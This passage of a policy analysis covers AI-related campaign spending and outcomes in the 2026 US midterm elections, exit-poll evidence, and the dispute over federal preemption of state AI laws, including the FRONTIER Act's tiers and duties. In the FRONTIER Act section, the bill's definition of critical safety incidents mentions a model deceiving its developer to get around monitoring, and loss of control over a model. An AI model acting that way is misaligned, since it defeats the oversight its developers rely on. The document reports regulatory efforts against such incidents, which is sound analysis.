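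Surveys also make people pay attention. Battiston and colleagues required participants to answer questions about the speech before continuing, whereas a voter can skip an advertisement, so these experiments may overestimate the effect of a single message. But a campaign can repeat its message for months, and a real incident can return to the news with every new report or hearing. Reading a headline once cannot reproduce that exposure, so the experiments may also underestimate how much events can affect opinion. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear power, where accidents and perceived risk have strongly affected what rules people want.

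## The 2026 United States midterm elections

Survey experiments don't reproduce the months of a campaign in which each side responds to the other. In 2026, well-funded groups ran advertisements both for and against candidates who wanted to regulate AI. On November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Advocates of AI regulation claimed part of the credit, but there is little evidence to support their claim.

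### The networks and their money

Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules that override state laws, launched in August 2025. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, followed a few months later to counter it. Sledge traces the networks' model to Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. In 2024, Fairshake used its huge reserves to punish candidates who opposed the rules its donors wanted and to reward friendly candidates in both parties. Each AI network likewise has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

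Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to federal filings described by Stan. Greg Brockman gave another $25 million, according to a wire report on the results carried by NDTV Profit. The network spent at least $54 million and had just over $20 million left, so these three gifts, totaling $75 million, could account for nearly all its money. Much of the $140 million in commitments it had announced apparently never arrived.

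Public First's funders are harder to identify. NDTV Profit describes it as funded by Dario Amodei and other AI safety advocates, but Amodei's $1 million is a small part of the $63 million the network says it spent, and Anthropic did not allow its donation to be used on elections. Most of the campaign money must therefore have come from other donors.

Reports of the totals also differ because they count different things.

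| Amount | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| More than $63 million | Public First's midterm spending, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's midterm spending | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending in the primaries | Sledge |

The first two amounts add up to $117 million, $38 million more than the third. Part of the gap is spending on races outside Congress, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governor's race. Staff, polling and general advertising about AI may explain much of the rest, since groups do not report these as spending for or against a candidate. The $79 million is probably the best figure for money spent directly on congressional races. Sledge's $50.7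 million comes from Federal Election Commission records but leaves out the general election.

Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC, launched in June 2026 to counter Leading the Future and similar groups. Shaunna Thomas founded the PAC, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules.

None of these groups came close to the biggest spenders. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the elections and Fairshake spent $166 million, according to NDTV Profit.

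### Win rates in safe and competitive races

NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won (85 percent), with two races still uncalled, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First (59 percent). Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, and many had little record on AI, so its higher win rate is weak evidence that opposing regulation was the better position. A group that backed 40 certain winners and lost all eight of its close races would still have a win rate of 83 percent.

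A fairer measure compares the number of wins with the number that forecasters expected:

$$\text{Excess wins} = W - \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Here $W$ is the number of a group's $n$ candidates who won, and $p_i$ is the chance of winning that forecasters gave candidate $i$ before the election. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives an example from 2024. The advocacy group Stand With Crypto endorsed 39 candidates, 27 of whom had at least a 90 percent chance of winning. About 24 of those 27 should have won even if the group had done nothing. The measure is imperfect because forecasters may have already accounted for the group's spending in their odds.

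White's tracker of technology money counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning to one party. By the morning after the election, news organizations had called 12 competitive races in which crypto or AI groups had spent money, and the side those groups backed had lost nine. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Of the $74.7 million, $64 million came from the crypto industry's effort to keep Sherrod Brown from winning a Senate seat in Ohio. The next table includes only the AI money in White's list.

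| Race | AI group | What it paid for | Did its side win the seat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and allies | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | No |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | No |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | No |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | No |
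| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | No |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | No |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | No |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 against Buckhout | Yes |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Yes |
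| Colorado 8th District | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Yes |

The conservative group Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit.

The candidates' party explains the results in this table better than AI policy does. AI groups backed Republicans eight times and lost seven, while both efforts against Republicans succeeded. Public First, which wants stricter rules, also lost when it backed a Republican in Alabama. Stan notes that Fortune found the same pattern in the closest races, where most Republicans backed by either AI network lost.

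The AI networks mostly avoided such races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. White found that nearly three-quarters of the money went to competitive races, but that figure includes the crypto industry's enormous spending in Ohio and Nebraska.

Outside money did better in primaries. White, in *Election results*, found that crypto and AI groups achieved their goal in 80 of 88 seats where they spent on primaries, failed in four and had mixed results in four. But 28 percent of the money was on the losing side, so the failures must have been expensive. Primary voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates, which probably makes advertising more persuasive. Still, it is hard to identify a primary that AI money decided. Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee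 of North Carolina defeat a progressive challenger in March. NDTV Profit calls her victory narrow, while Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, write that she won easily.

A donor may also back a candidate who is sure to win in order to gain access later. That access can be very valuable to companies that want to stop legislation, but the donation does not reliably secure the candidate's agreement. After Leading the Future had spent its $2 million, Donalds came out in favor of state AI rules that the network's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

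### The New York primary

The most expensive contest over AI was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. One candidate, State Assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's frontier-safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge's count from federal records is $21.3 million for both networks, while other reports give $23 million. Either total is around two-fifths of the networks' spending on all primaries.

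Bores finished second to Micah Lasher despite having nearly twice as much AI money on his side as against him, so the result doesn't show that the side with more money wins. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters disliked Bores's position on AI. Voters had other reasons to choose between the two men, and nobody can say whether Bores would have won if both networks had stayed out. Still, a legislator in another state could easily conclude that writing an AI law brings $8 million in attacks and ends a career.

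Leading the Future gained little from the seat itself, since the winner also supported AI safety, but it could hope to deter other politicians from supporting it. In terms of the worked example on legislators' incentives, a politician who had watched the race would expect a larger $L$, the share of the vote lost to opponents' advertising.

The victory also hurt the network. According to NDTV Profit, it mobilized AI safety advocates, and Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million after massive pushback from OpenAI's employees. The $25 million was about three times what Leading the Future had spent against Bores. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it and said he would not give again. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

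Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Observers told Sledge that the AI groups had realized how unpopular the technology had become. Both explanations may be right, since public hostility to AI made the Bores race more embarrassing for OpenAI. If a group has to stop attacking candidates after its first major success, its threats against the next author of an AI law become less believable.

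On election night, Bores told Miller and colleagues that allying with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". South Carolina was a better example of this than his own race five months earlier, which he lost to a campaign that had the industry's help.

### South Carolina, Colorado and California

In South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024, Republican Senator Darline Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Graham had received more from AI groups than any other candidate in a competitive general election. NDTV Profit and White put the amount at about $4.1 million, while Stan and Miller and colleagues give $4.8 million. The higher figure covers two super PACs and probably includes some late spending.

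Brad Carson of Public First said the result showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". That is a reasonable reading, but spending by Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, can't have been the main cause of Graham's trouble, because the group entered the race in the final weeks, when the seat already looked vulnerable. Andrews also ran on much more than data centers, including protections for children online and phone-free schools.

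Democrats also took a safe-looking Senate seat from the Republicans in Kansas, where AI groups spent only $81,000, about one-fiftieth of what they spent in South Carolina. Two states are far too few to estimate the effect of the money, but the Kansas result suggests that Graham might have lost without it.

Manny Rutinel's victory in Colorado's 8th District is better evidence for supporters of regulation. Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, made his work on AI regulation central to his campaign and unseated a Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. Public First spent about $600,000 against Evans. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen but focused mainly on AI regulation, had spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in the primary. His victory shows that a politician can help write a major AI law, campaign on it and win a competitive seat. The law may not have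 won him votes, though, since many Democrats who had never written one also beat Republicans.

Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047 and SB 53, also won a House seat with Public First's help. He ran in San Francisco, where a Republican had almost no chance, so his victory is weak evidence about swing voters. It matters more for Congress, where he and Rutinel will bring experience negotiating the details of AI laws against company lobbyists. Culpepper's work on quiet politics suggests that legislators usually depend on business for such knowledge.

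### What voters told exit pollsters

In CNN's exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote and another 33 percent called them a major factor, for a total of 56 percent, the figure NBC News reported. Corruption and the cost of living were each crucial or major factors for about 90 percent of voters.

CNN, NBC and CBS reported these results separately but were probably all using the same interviews, so their results do not confirm one another. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) reports that the polling firm SSRS interviewed tens of thousands of voters for several news outlets.

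The answers are hard to interpret because voters could call any number of issues crucial or major. The figures for corruption, the cost of living and AI add up to about 236 percent. Most voters who said AI mattered must also have said the cost of living did. Sampling error is a smaller problem, since the full sample had a margin of error of only 0.6 points.

But data centers ranked low in polls that made people choose between issues. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a pre-election NBC poll found 3 percent of voters considered AI data centers the country's most important issue. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centers but greater concern about the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

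Reason answers that 3 percent is far more than the issue would have drawn in 2024. It also argues that voters dislike data centers mainly because they expect higher electricity prices, so some of their anger shows up in polls as concern about the cost of living. This is plausible, and it means 3 percent probably underestimates how many votes data centers affected. But it also makes the result less relevant to AI safety groups, because a voter angry about an electricity bill may have no opinion about how AI companies test their models.

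NBC's exit poll also found that two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. The question measured what voters thought of AI, not how much the issue mattered to them, and the result is the clearest evidence that people who voted were as wary of AI as respondents to ordinary polls.

### Whether AI decided the election

Aidan Yao, of the Amundi Investment Institute, told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, according to The Free Press Journal. But CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit poll that they were clearly a referendum on Trump.

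Much more evidence supports CBS's account. Most voters said that Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy, that his immigration efforts had gone too far and that military action against Iran was the wrong decision. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters in the AP Voter Poll wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump, while just under 2 in 10 wanted it to express support. Voters who opposed Trump had a reason to choose Democrats whether or not they cared about AI.

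Combining AI and data centers in one question makes it impossible to tell what voters meant. Someone worried about noise from a planned data center could give the same answer as someone worried about human extinction. In the August survey of 1,000 adults, only 13 percent of respondents cited distrust of AI or the industry as a reason for opposing a local data center. If voters in November were similar, many of the 56 percent were probably thinking about land, water or electricity.

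Even strong opposition to data centers did not reliably lead people to vote for Democrats. CBS News found that most people who voted Republican also opposed having one built in their community. The National Memo reports an estimate that only 6 percent of Republican voters chose a Democrat, up from 5 percent in 2024. More of the people who voted Republican in 2024 stayed home. AI might have discouraged some of them from voting, but so might prices or the war.

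Exit polls also lack a comparison group. CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed data centers in Ohio voted for Brown, but Democrats were more hostile to AI than Republicans before the campaign began, so many of these people would have voted for Brown anyway. Some voters may also have chosen a Democrat for other reasons, heard that candidate attack data centers, and then told the pollster that data centers were a major factor.

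Reason cites an analysis of advertising which found that Democrats who featured data centers tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Shortly before the election, campaign operatives from both parties had told the New York Post that the message was performing badly. Reason attributes this to candidates of both parties having turned against data centers, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to try a new issue, as Mayhew would expect, and would have done worse with any message. The finding is therefore weak evidence that the advertisements failed, but it counts against the claim that they won the election.

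NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a Hart Research poll in which battleground voters gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers. Climate Power, which released the poll, has an interest in the result, and voters can prefer a party on an issue without basing their vote on it. Democrats also had an advantage on the economy and corruption, so some advantage on data centers is unsurprising.

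A convincing test of AI's effect on the vote would require interviewing the same voters before and after a campaign, or comparing similar districts in which only some candidates ran on AI. Without one, it is fair to say that AI probably helped Democrats a little and that being seen as friendly to the industry became a liability. The evidence does not come close to showing that AI decided the election. Democrats won the House by more than 80 seats, and an issue that moved a few close races could not account for that margin.

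### How the winners read the result

Politicians act on what they believe about voters, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, predicted that members of Congress would now fear opposing voters on AI more than they feared the industry's spending. Carson expects AI safety to become a test for candidates of both parties in 2028. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that AI and data centers had certainly been a factor and that her party's message about beating China had not resonated.

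Democrats who agreed that voters had given them a mandate did not agree on its content. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants the House to make protecting "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires" a top priority. Foushee promised to regulate chatbots and to demand federal transparency and technical standards for generative AI. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts talked about the number of subpoenas Democrats would print. The exit poll is consistent with any of these positions because it included no question about what voters wanted Congress to do.

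Investigations were the most common early promise. Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026) collects lawmakers' statements on AI companies, data centers, surveillance, chip exports and other subjects. On November 23, for example, the Democratic House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised an investigation of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Hearings fit Mayhew's theory because they let members take positions on television. Committee chairs can also open an inquiry without a vote of the whole House, as The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees* (2026) explains. Hearings could also help AI safety groups by making companies disclose safety incidents, which Lau and colleagues list among the expected subjects.

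Passing a law is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, two-thirds of each house would have to vote to override him. If every member voted and no Democrat defected, that would take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, cited the 60-vote rule in advising supporters of regulation to "focus on a broad coalition for action". Leading the Future would benefit if a broad coalition produced a weaker bill, but Hunt is right about the arithmetic. Even after a large Democratic victory, a bill that only Democrats support will not become law in the next two years.

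By early December, more than two dozen House members had joined the new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. The caucus plans to help write bills and to assess the causes of serious AI incidents for Congress. This could make a focusing event more useful to AI safety groups, since members would have both an explanation and a proposal soon after it.

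Democrats in state government may regulate AI sooner than Congress does. The party flipped six governorships, which gave it 30, and won full control of six more state governments. Those states can pass AI laws without Republican votes, though Congress could override them.

### The dispute over a select committee

House Democrats also have to decide which committee will handle AI. Several could claim the subject, and a select committee, created for a particular purpose, could handle it in one place. Jeffries declined to rule one out in October. By November, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues, several Democrats in line to lead committees were trying to stop it because it would take over subjects their committees handle.

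Republicans had the same dispute when they ran the House. In February 2025 Obernolte, who had led a bipartisan task force on AI, told Axios (2025) that he was pushing for a select committee and that the existing committees thought he wanted to "steal their jurisdiction". Ten months later, Jeffries set up a House Democratic commission on AI. Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office (2025) announced that Foushee, Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer would lead it, with Lofgren and Frank Pallone as additional chairs because they were the senior Democrats on the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees. The committees were therefore represented on the commission, and they kept their jurisdiction because a party commission has no power over legislation.

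A select committee would be a greater threat. Lofgren expects to chair the Science Committee. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* reports that AI is one of her three legislative priorities, although she thinks politicization may make it harder to legislate on than quantum technology or fusion. A popular subject gives any chair in her position hearings, press coverage and bills to claim credit for, and a select committee would give much of that to a colleague.

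AI safety groups could reasonably support or oppose a House select committee on AI. The committee would have members and staff who worked on AI full time, and its hearings could keep the subject in the news. But select committees often lack the power to send bills to the House floor. A frontier-safety bill might still need the approval of the chairs who had opposed the new committee, and they would have less reason to help the bill.

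In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint House-Senate committee on AI, lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on December 1, and Schumer has not said what he thinks of the idea. The House's decision on a select committee will appear in the rules package that members adopt when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). The House could still create a select committee later, but by then the chairs of existing committees would have their own AI hearings and staff to defend.

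## The fight over whether federal law should override state AI laws

States have passed most American AI laws, so companies that want fewer rules have asked the federal government to override those laws. Congress refused twice in 2025. President Trump then tried to weaken state laws without Congress, and by late 2026 the leading House bill combined federal safety duties with a limited override. The opponents who won in 2025 included child-protection groups, musicians, Republican governors and people who feared AI could cause human extinction. They are the clearest example so far of a broad coalition on AI, although they united only to block the override.

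### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill, which the House passed by one vote. Special budget rules let the Senate pass the bill by a simple majority, without a filibuster, but required each provision to affect the federal budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money. A state that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws.

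The opponents had different reasons:

- Child-protection groups relied on state laws about online safety and wanted new ones on chatbots. Congress was offering no federal rules in their place.
- Musicians and record companies wanted to keep laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices from AI imitation.
- State officials wanted to keep their own powers. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress against the moratorium, and so did 17 Republican governors.
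- Some conservatives objected on grounds of federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she had voted for the bill without knowing that the moratorium was in it.
- AI safety groups expected dangerous systems well before the ten years were over. Dario Amodei argued in the New York Times that the moratorium was too blunt, and proposed a federal transparency rule for AI developers instead.

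People who gave these reasons would not necessarily have supported the same alternative. Amodei wanted a federal rule, which a governor who believed in states' rights might also have opposed.

In late June, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who had objected on behalf of children and musicians. The deal cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. But the exemptions covered only laws that did not place an undue or disproportionate burden on AI systems, and a company could have argued in court that almost any strict child-safety law did. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to remove the moratorium. On July 1 the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1.

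That count greatly overstates how many senators had opposed the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove it once he had lost Blackburn's support, since he had nothing to gain from being on the losing side. The moratorium's supporters also had reason to give way because Trump wanted the tax bill by July 4, and it could pass without any AI provision.

### The defense bill and the executive branch

Later in 2025, House Republican leaders tried to add an override to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense bill every year, so members often attach provisions that would struggle to pass alone. This attempt also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

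Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directs the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also bars states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving part of the $42.5 billion in a federal broadband program, much as Cruz had tried to do by statute. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would leave state child-safety laws alone. The White House published its framework for that law on March 20, 2026, and called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

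The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, followed on July 1 with a 2-to-0 vote to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that existing federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. A policy statement gives an agency's interpretation of the law, which a court can reject.

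By late November 2026 no court had ruled on the theory, but the administration's pressure may have worked in at least one state. In February, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate, calling a frontier-safety bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia "unfixable". The bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June, with 69.5 percent of the vote.

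Colorado is a less certain case. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's AI Act, and in May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. But Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, so he may have wanted the change even without the lawsuits.

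### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. The Institute for Law & AI reports that he persuaded Lori Trahan, who wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to act. On June 4, 2026, they published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large developers to undergo audits twice a year and, for three years, overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models.

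Two technology trade groups supported the draft, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), so Tech Times overstates the reaction when it describes near-universal rejection. But Public Citizen, the labor federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Knowledge all criticized the override, and the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not be "the basis for productive dialogue". A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft on June 16, warning that technology companies would use the override in court to attack other state laws.

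The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills because a single bill would have had to go through up to eight committees. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. (Crowell & Moring's June date for the bill is the date of the draft.) The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tier below.

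| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; pay for an independent audit every year |
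| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Give a licensed outside organization continuing access to assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Critical safety incidents include theft of a model, loss of control over it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A company that breaks the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day.

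The plan and the audit would apply only to developers that meet both the revenue test and the spending test, so a company that spent $5 billion on a dangerous model but had not yet sold anything would escape them. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods let companies build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

#### What states could no longer do

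Section 9(b) would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reports. Trahan's summary names the laws it is aimed at, the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still:

- enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers
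- regulate the businesses and people who use AI systems
- protect minors, including through age verification and parental controls
- set rules for their own purchase and use of AI.

State attorneys general could also opt in to receive developers' reports and sue for the federal penalties.

The bill text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), does not define "new", so a company and a state could end up in court over whether a state rule that merely repeats a federal one is allowed. The override also covers more developers than the federal duties do. The duties apply only to frontier developers, but Section 9 protects anyone who builds an AI model. This difference matters most for incident reports, because that clause covers safety incidents involving any "AI model", so a state might be unable to require a report from a developer the federal rules do not cover.

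On November 19, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with floor preemption.

| Version | State rules it would override | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| June 4 draft | Laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models | Three years, unless Congress renewed it |
| July 23 bill | New duties on developers in the three areas | None in Section 9 |
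| November 19 outline | Rules less protective than the federal ones | Full text not yet released |

At a panel on December 1, Fiefia criticized the three-year override, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies even more strongly to the July bill, in which the sponsors narrowed the override but made it permanent.

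A federal floor would leave stricter state laws in place, but someone would have to decide which laws are stricter. Suppose a state requires developers to report a loss of control within one day but doesn't require an outside audit, while federal law gives them longer to report but requires the audit. A court that compared the laws as a whole might find the state's weaker and strike it down, while one that compared them rule by rule would keep the one-day deadline and apply the federal audit requirement as well.

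### The arguments over one national rule

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants a single standard for all fifty states. In November 2025 its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expected from faster AI adoption. As Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out, the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate is also of little use for judging the FRONTIER Act, because it came out eight months before the bill and concerns state AI laws in general. A law that makes a few huge developers report safety incidents would hardly slow a hospital or a bank that wanted to use AI.

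CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, or about 12 percent. Companies have to follow only the enacted laws, and many would be subject to only some of those.

Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, argued more persuasively at the December panel that state laws can contradict one another and that small businesses are least able to work out how to comply. He gave the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect or keep. But the FRONTIER Act would not resolve that conflict, because it expressly leaves age verification to the states. Small businesses also do not train models with $10^{26}$ operations. The better argument for a national rule on frontier AI is that a catastrophe would not be confined to one state. Fiefia accepts this argument, and would leave catastrophic risks to the federal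 government and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel state laws without authority from Congress. If courts agree, Executive Order 14365 and the FTC's statement will have little legal force. The argument would not work against the FRONTIER Act, because Congress clearly can override state law. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, also told the panel that federal lawmakers should find the strongest state protections and match them. Judges could then settle direct conflicts between state and federal law under the ordinary rules, without a special preemption clause.

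State lawmakers also argue that they have acted while Congress has not, and that federal lawmakers can learn from what the states try. The FRONTIER Act supports their argument, because analysts at the law firm DLA Piper, whom Hendrix cites, thought the draft's safety provisions drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. A permanent override would stop states from experimenting further in the same three areas.

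AI safety groups also worry about enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who writes the bill's detailed rules and licenses the outside assessors. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies. If that official wrote weak rules, state attorneys general could enforce them but states could not add stronger ones. A federal floor, which would let states add stronger rules, would remove much of this danger.

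A federal floor would also remove much of what companies stand to gain. They might accept audits in exchange for a single set of rules, but with a floor they would face both the audits and stricter rules in some states. The July version offered companies more, yet CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising it. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would add requirements to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. This is a major concern of AI safety groups, but a Republican White House seems unlikely to accept both the new requirements and a floor.

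### Could exemptions split the coalition?

The moratorium united its opponents because it threatened all of their laws and offered them nothing in return. Groups could oppose it together without liking each other's laws or agreeing on a substitute, as long as each preferred existing law to the moratorium.

Exemptions change that calculation for one group at a time. The first attempt, Cruz's deal with Blackburn, won her support for about a day. The deal probably failed because its condition about burdens on AI systems made the exemptions unreliable, so its failure does not show that an exemption without that condition would fail too.

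The FRONTIER Act's exemptions have no such condition for laws that protect minors, and they have already changed one group's position. Public Knowledge criticized the June draft but supported the bill in July, after the sponsors limited the override to catastrophic risk and left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. This account comes from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, which had an interest in publicizing the group's support, but one would expect such a change from a group that works mainly on consumers' rights.

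The same could happen with artists. The June draft would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, which helps artists find out whether a company has used their work. The July bill covers only disclosures related to catastrophic risk, so the California law would probably survive.

The frontier-safety laws are the state laws still exposed to a federal override. They may well be popular, since Keith reports that Fiefia told the December panel that public support for mandatory audits appears strong. But groups that joined the coalition to protect children or musicians have little of their own to lose if Congress overrides those laws. Child-protection groups might keep defending them out of loyalty, or from fear that a narrow override would lead to a wider one. The state lawmakers' letter shows that the second concern is real. But a group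 with limited money and staff will usually spend them on its own laws first.

AI safety groups disagree about whether to fight a federal override of state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes one that thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The founder of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, by contrast, praised the July bill for its "new teeth". A safety group could reasonably give up three state laws for a stronger national one, whereas a group that wants state chatbot laws gains nothing from federal audits. Some safety groups could therefore break with their allies and accept an override that those allies still oppose.

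### From blocking to passing

The 99 to 1 vote is poor evidence that the Senate would pass a safety law, because passing a bill is harder than blocking one. Opponents only have to agree that a bill is bad, while supporters have to agree on its contents, find time for it in committee and on the floor, and get past the filibuster and the president. Congress passed no safety law in the seventeen months after the vote.

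A coalition that is good at blocking bills can also delay laws that some of its members want. The June draft included incident reports, audits and whistleblower protections, but Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO still objected because it would also have overridden state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. If he is right, preemption has been a bigger obstacle to a federal law than the safety duties.

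The coalition's power to block the bill did improve it, though. The sponsors narrowed the override seven weeks after the June protests, and Trahan offered a floor in November, after Democrats had won the House. The election probably influenced the second change more than the coalition did. But Obernolte and Trahan had seen two override attempts fail and had good reason to expect that a broad one would fail again.

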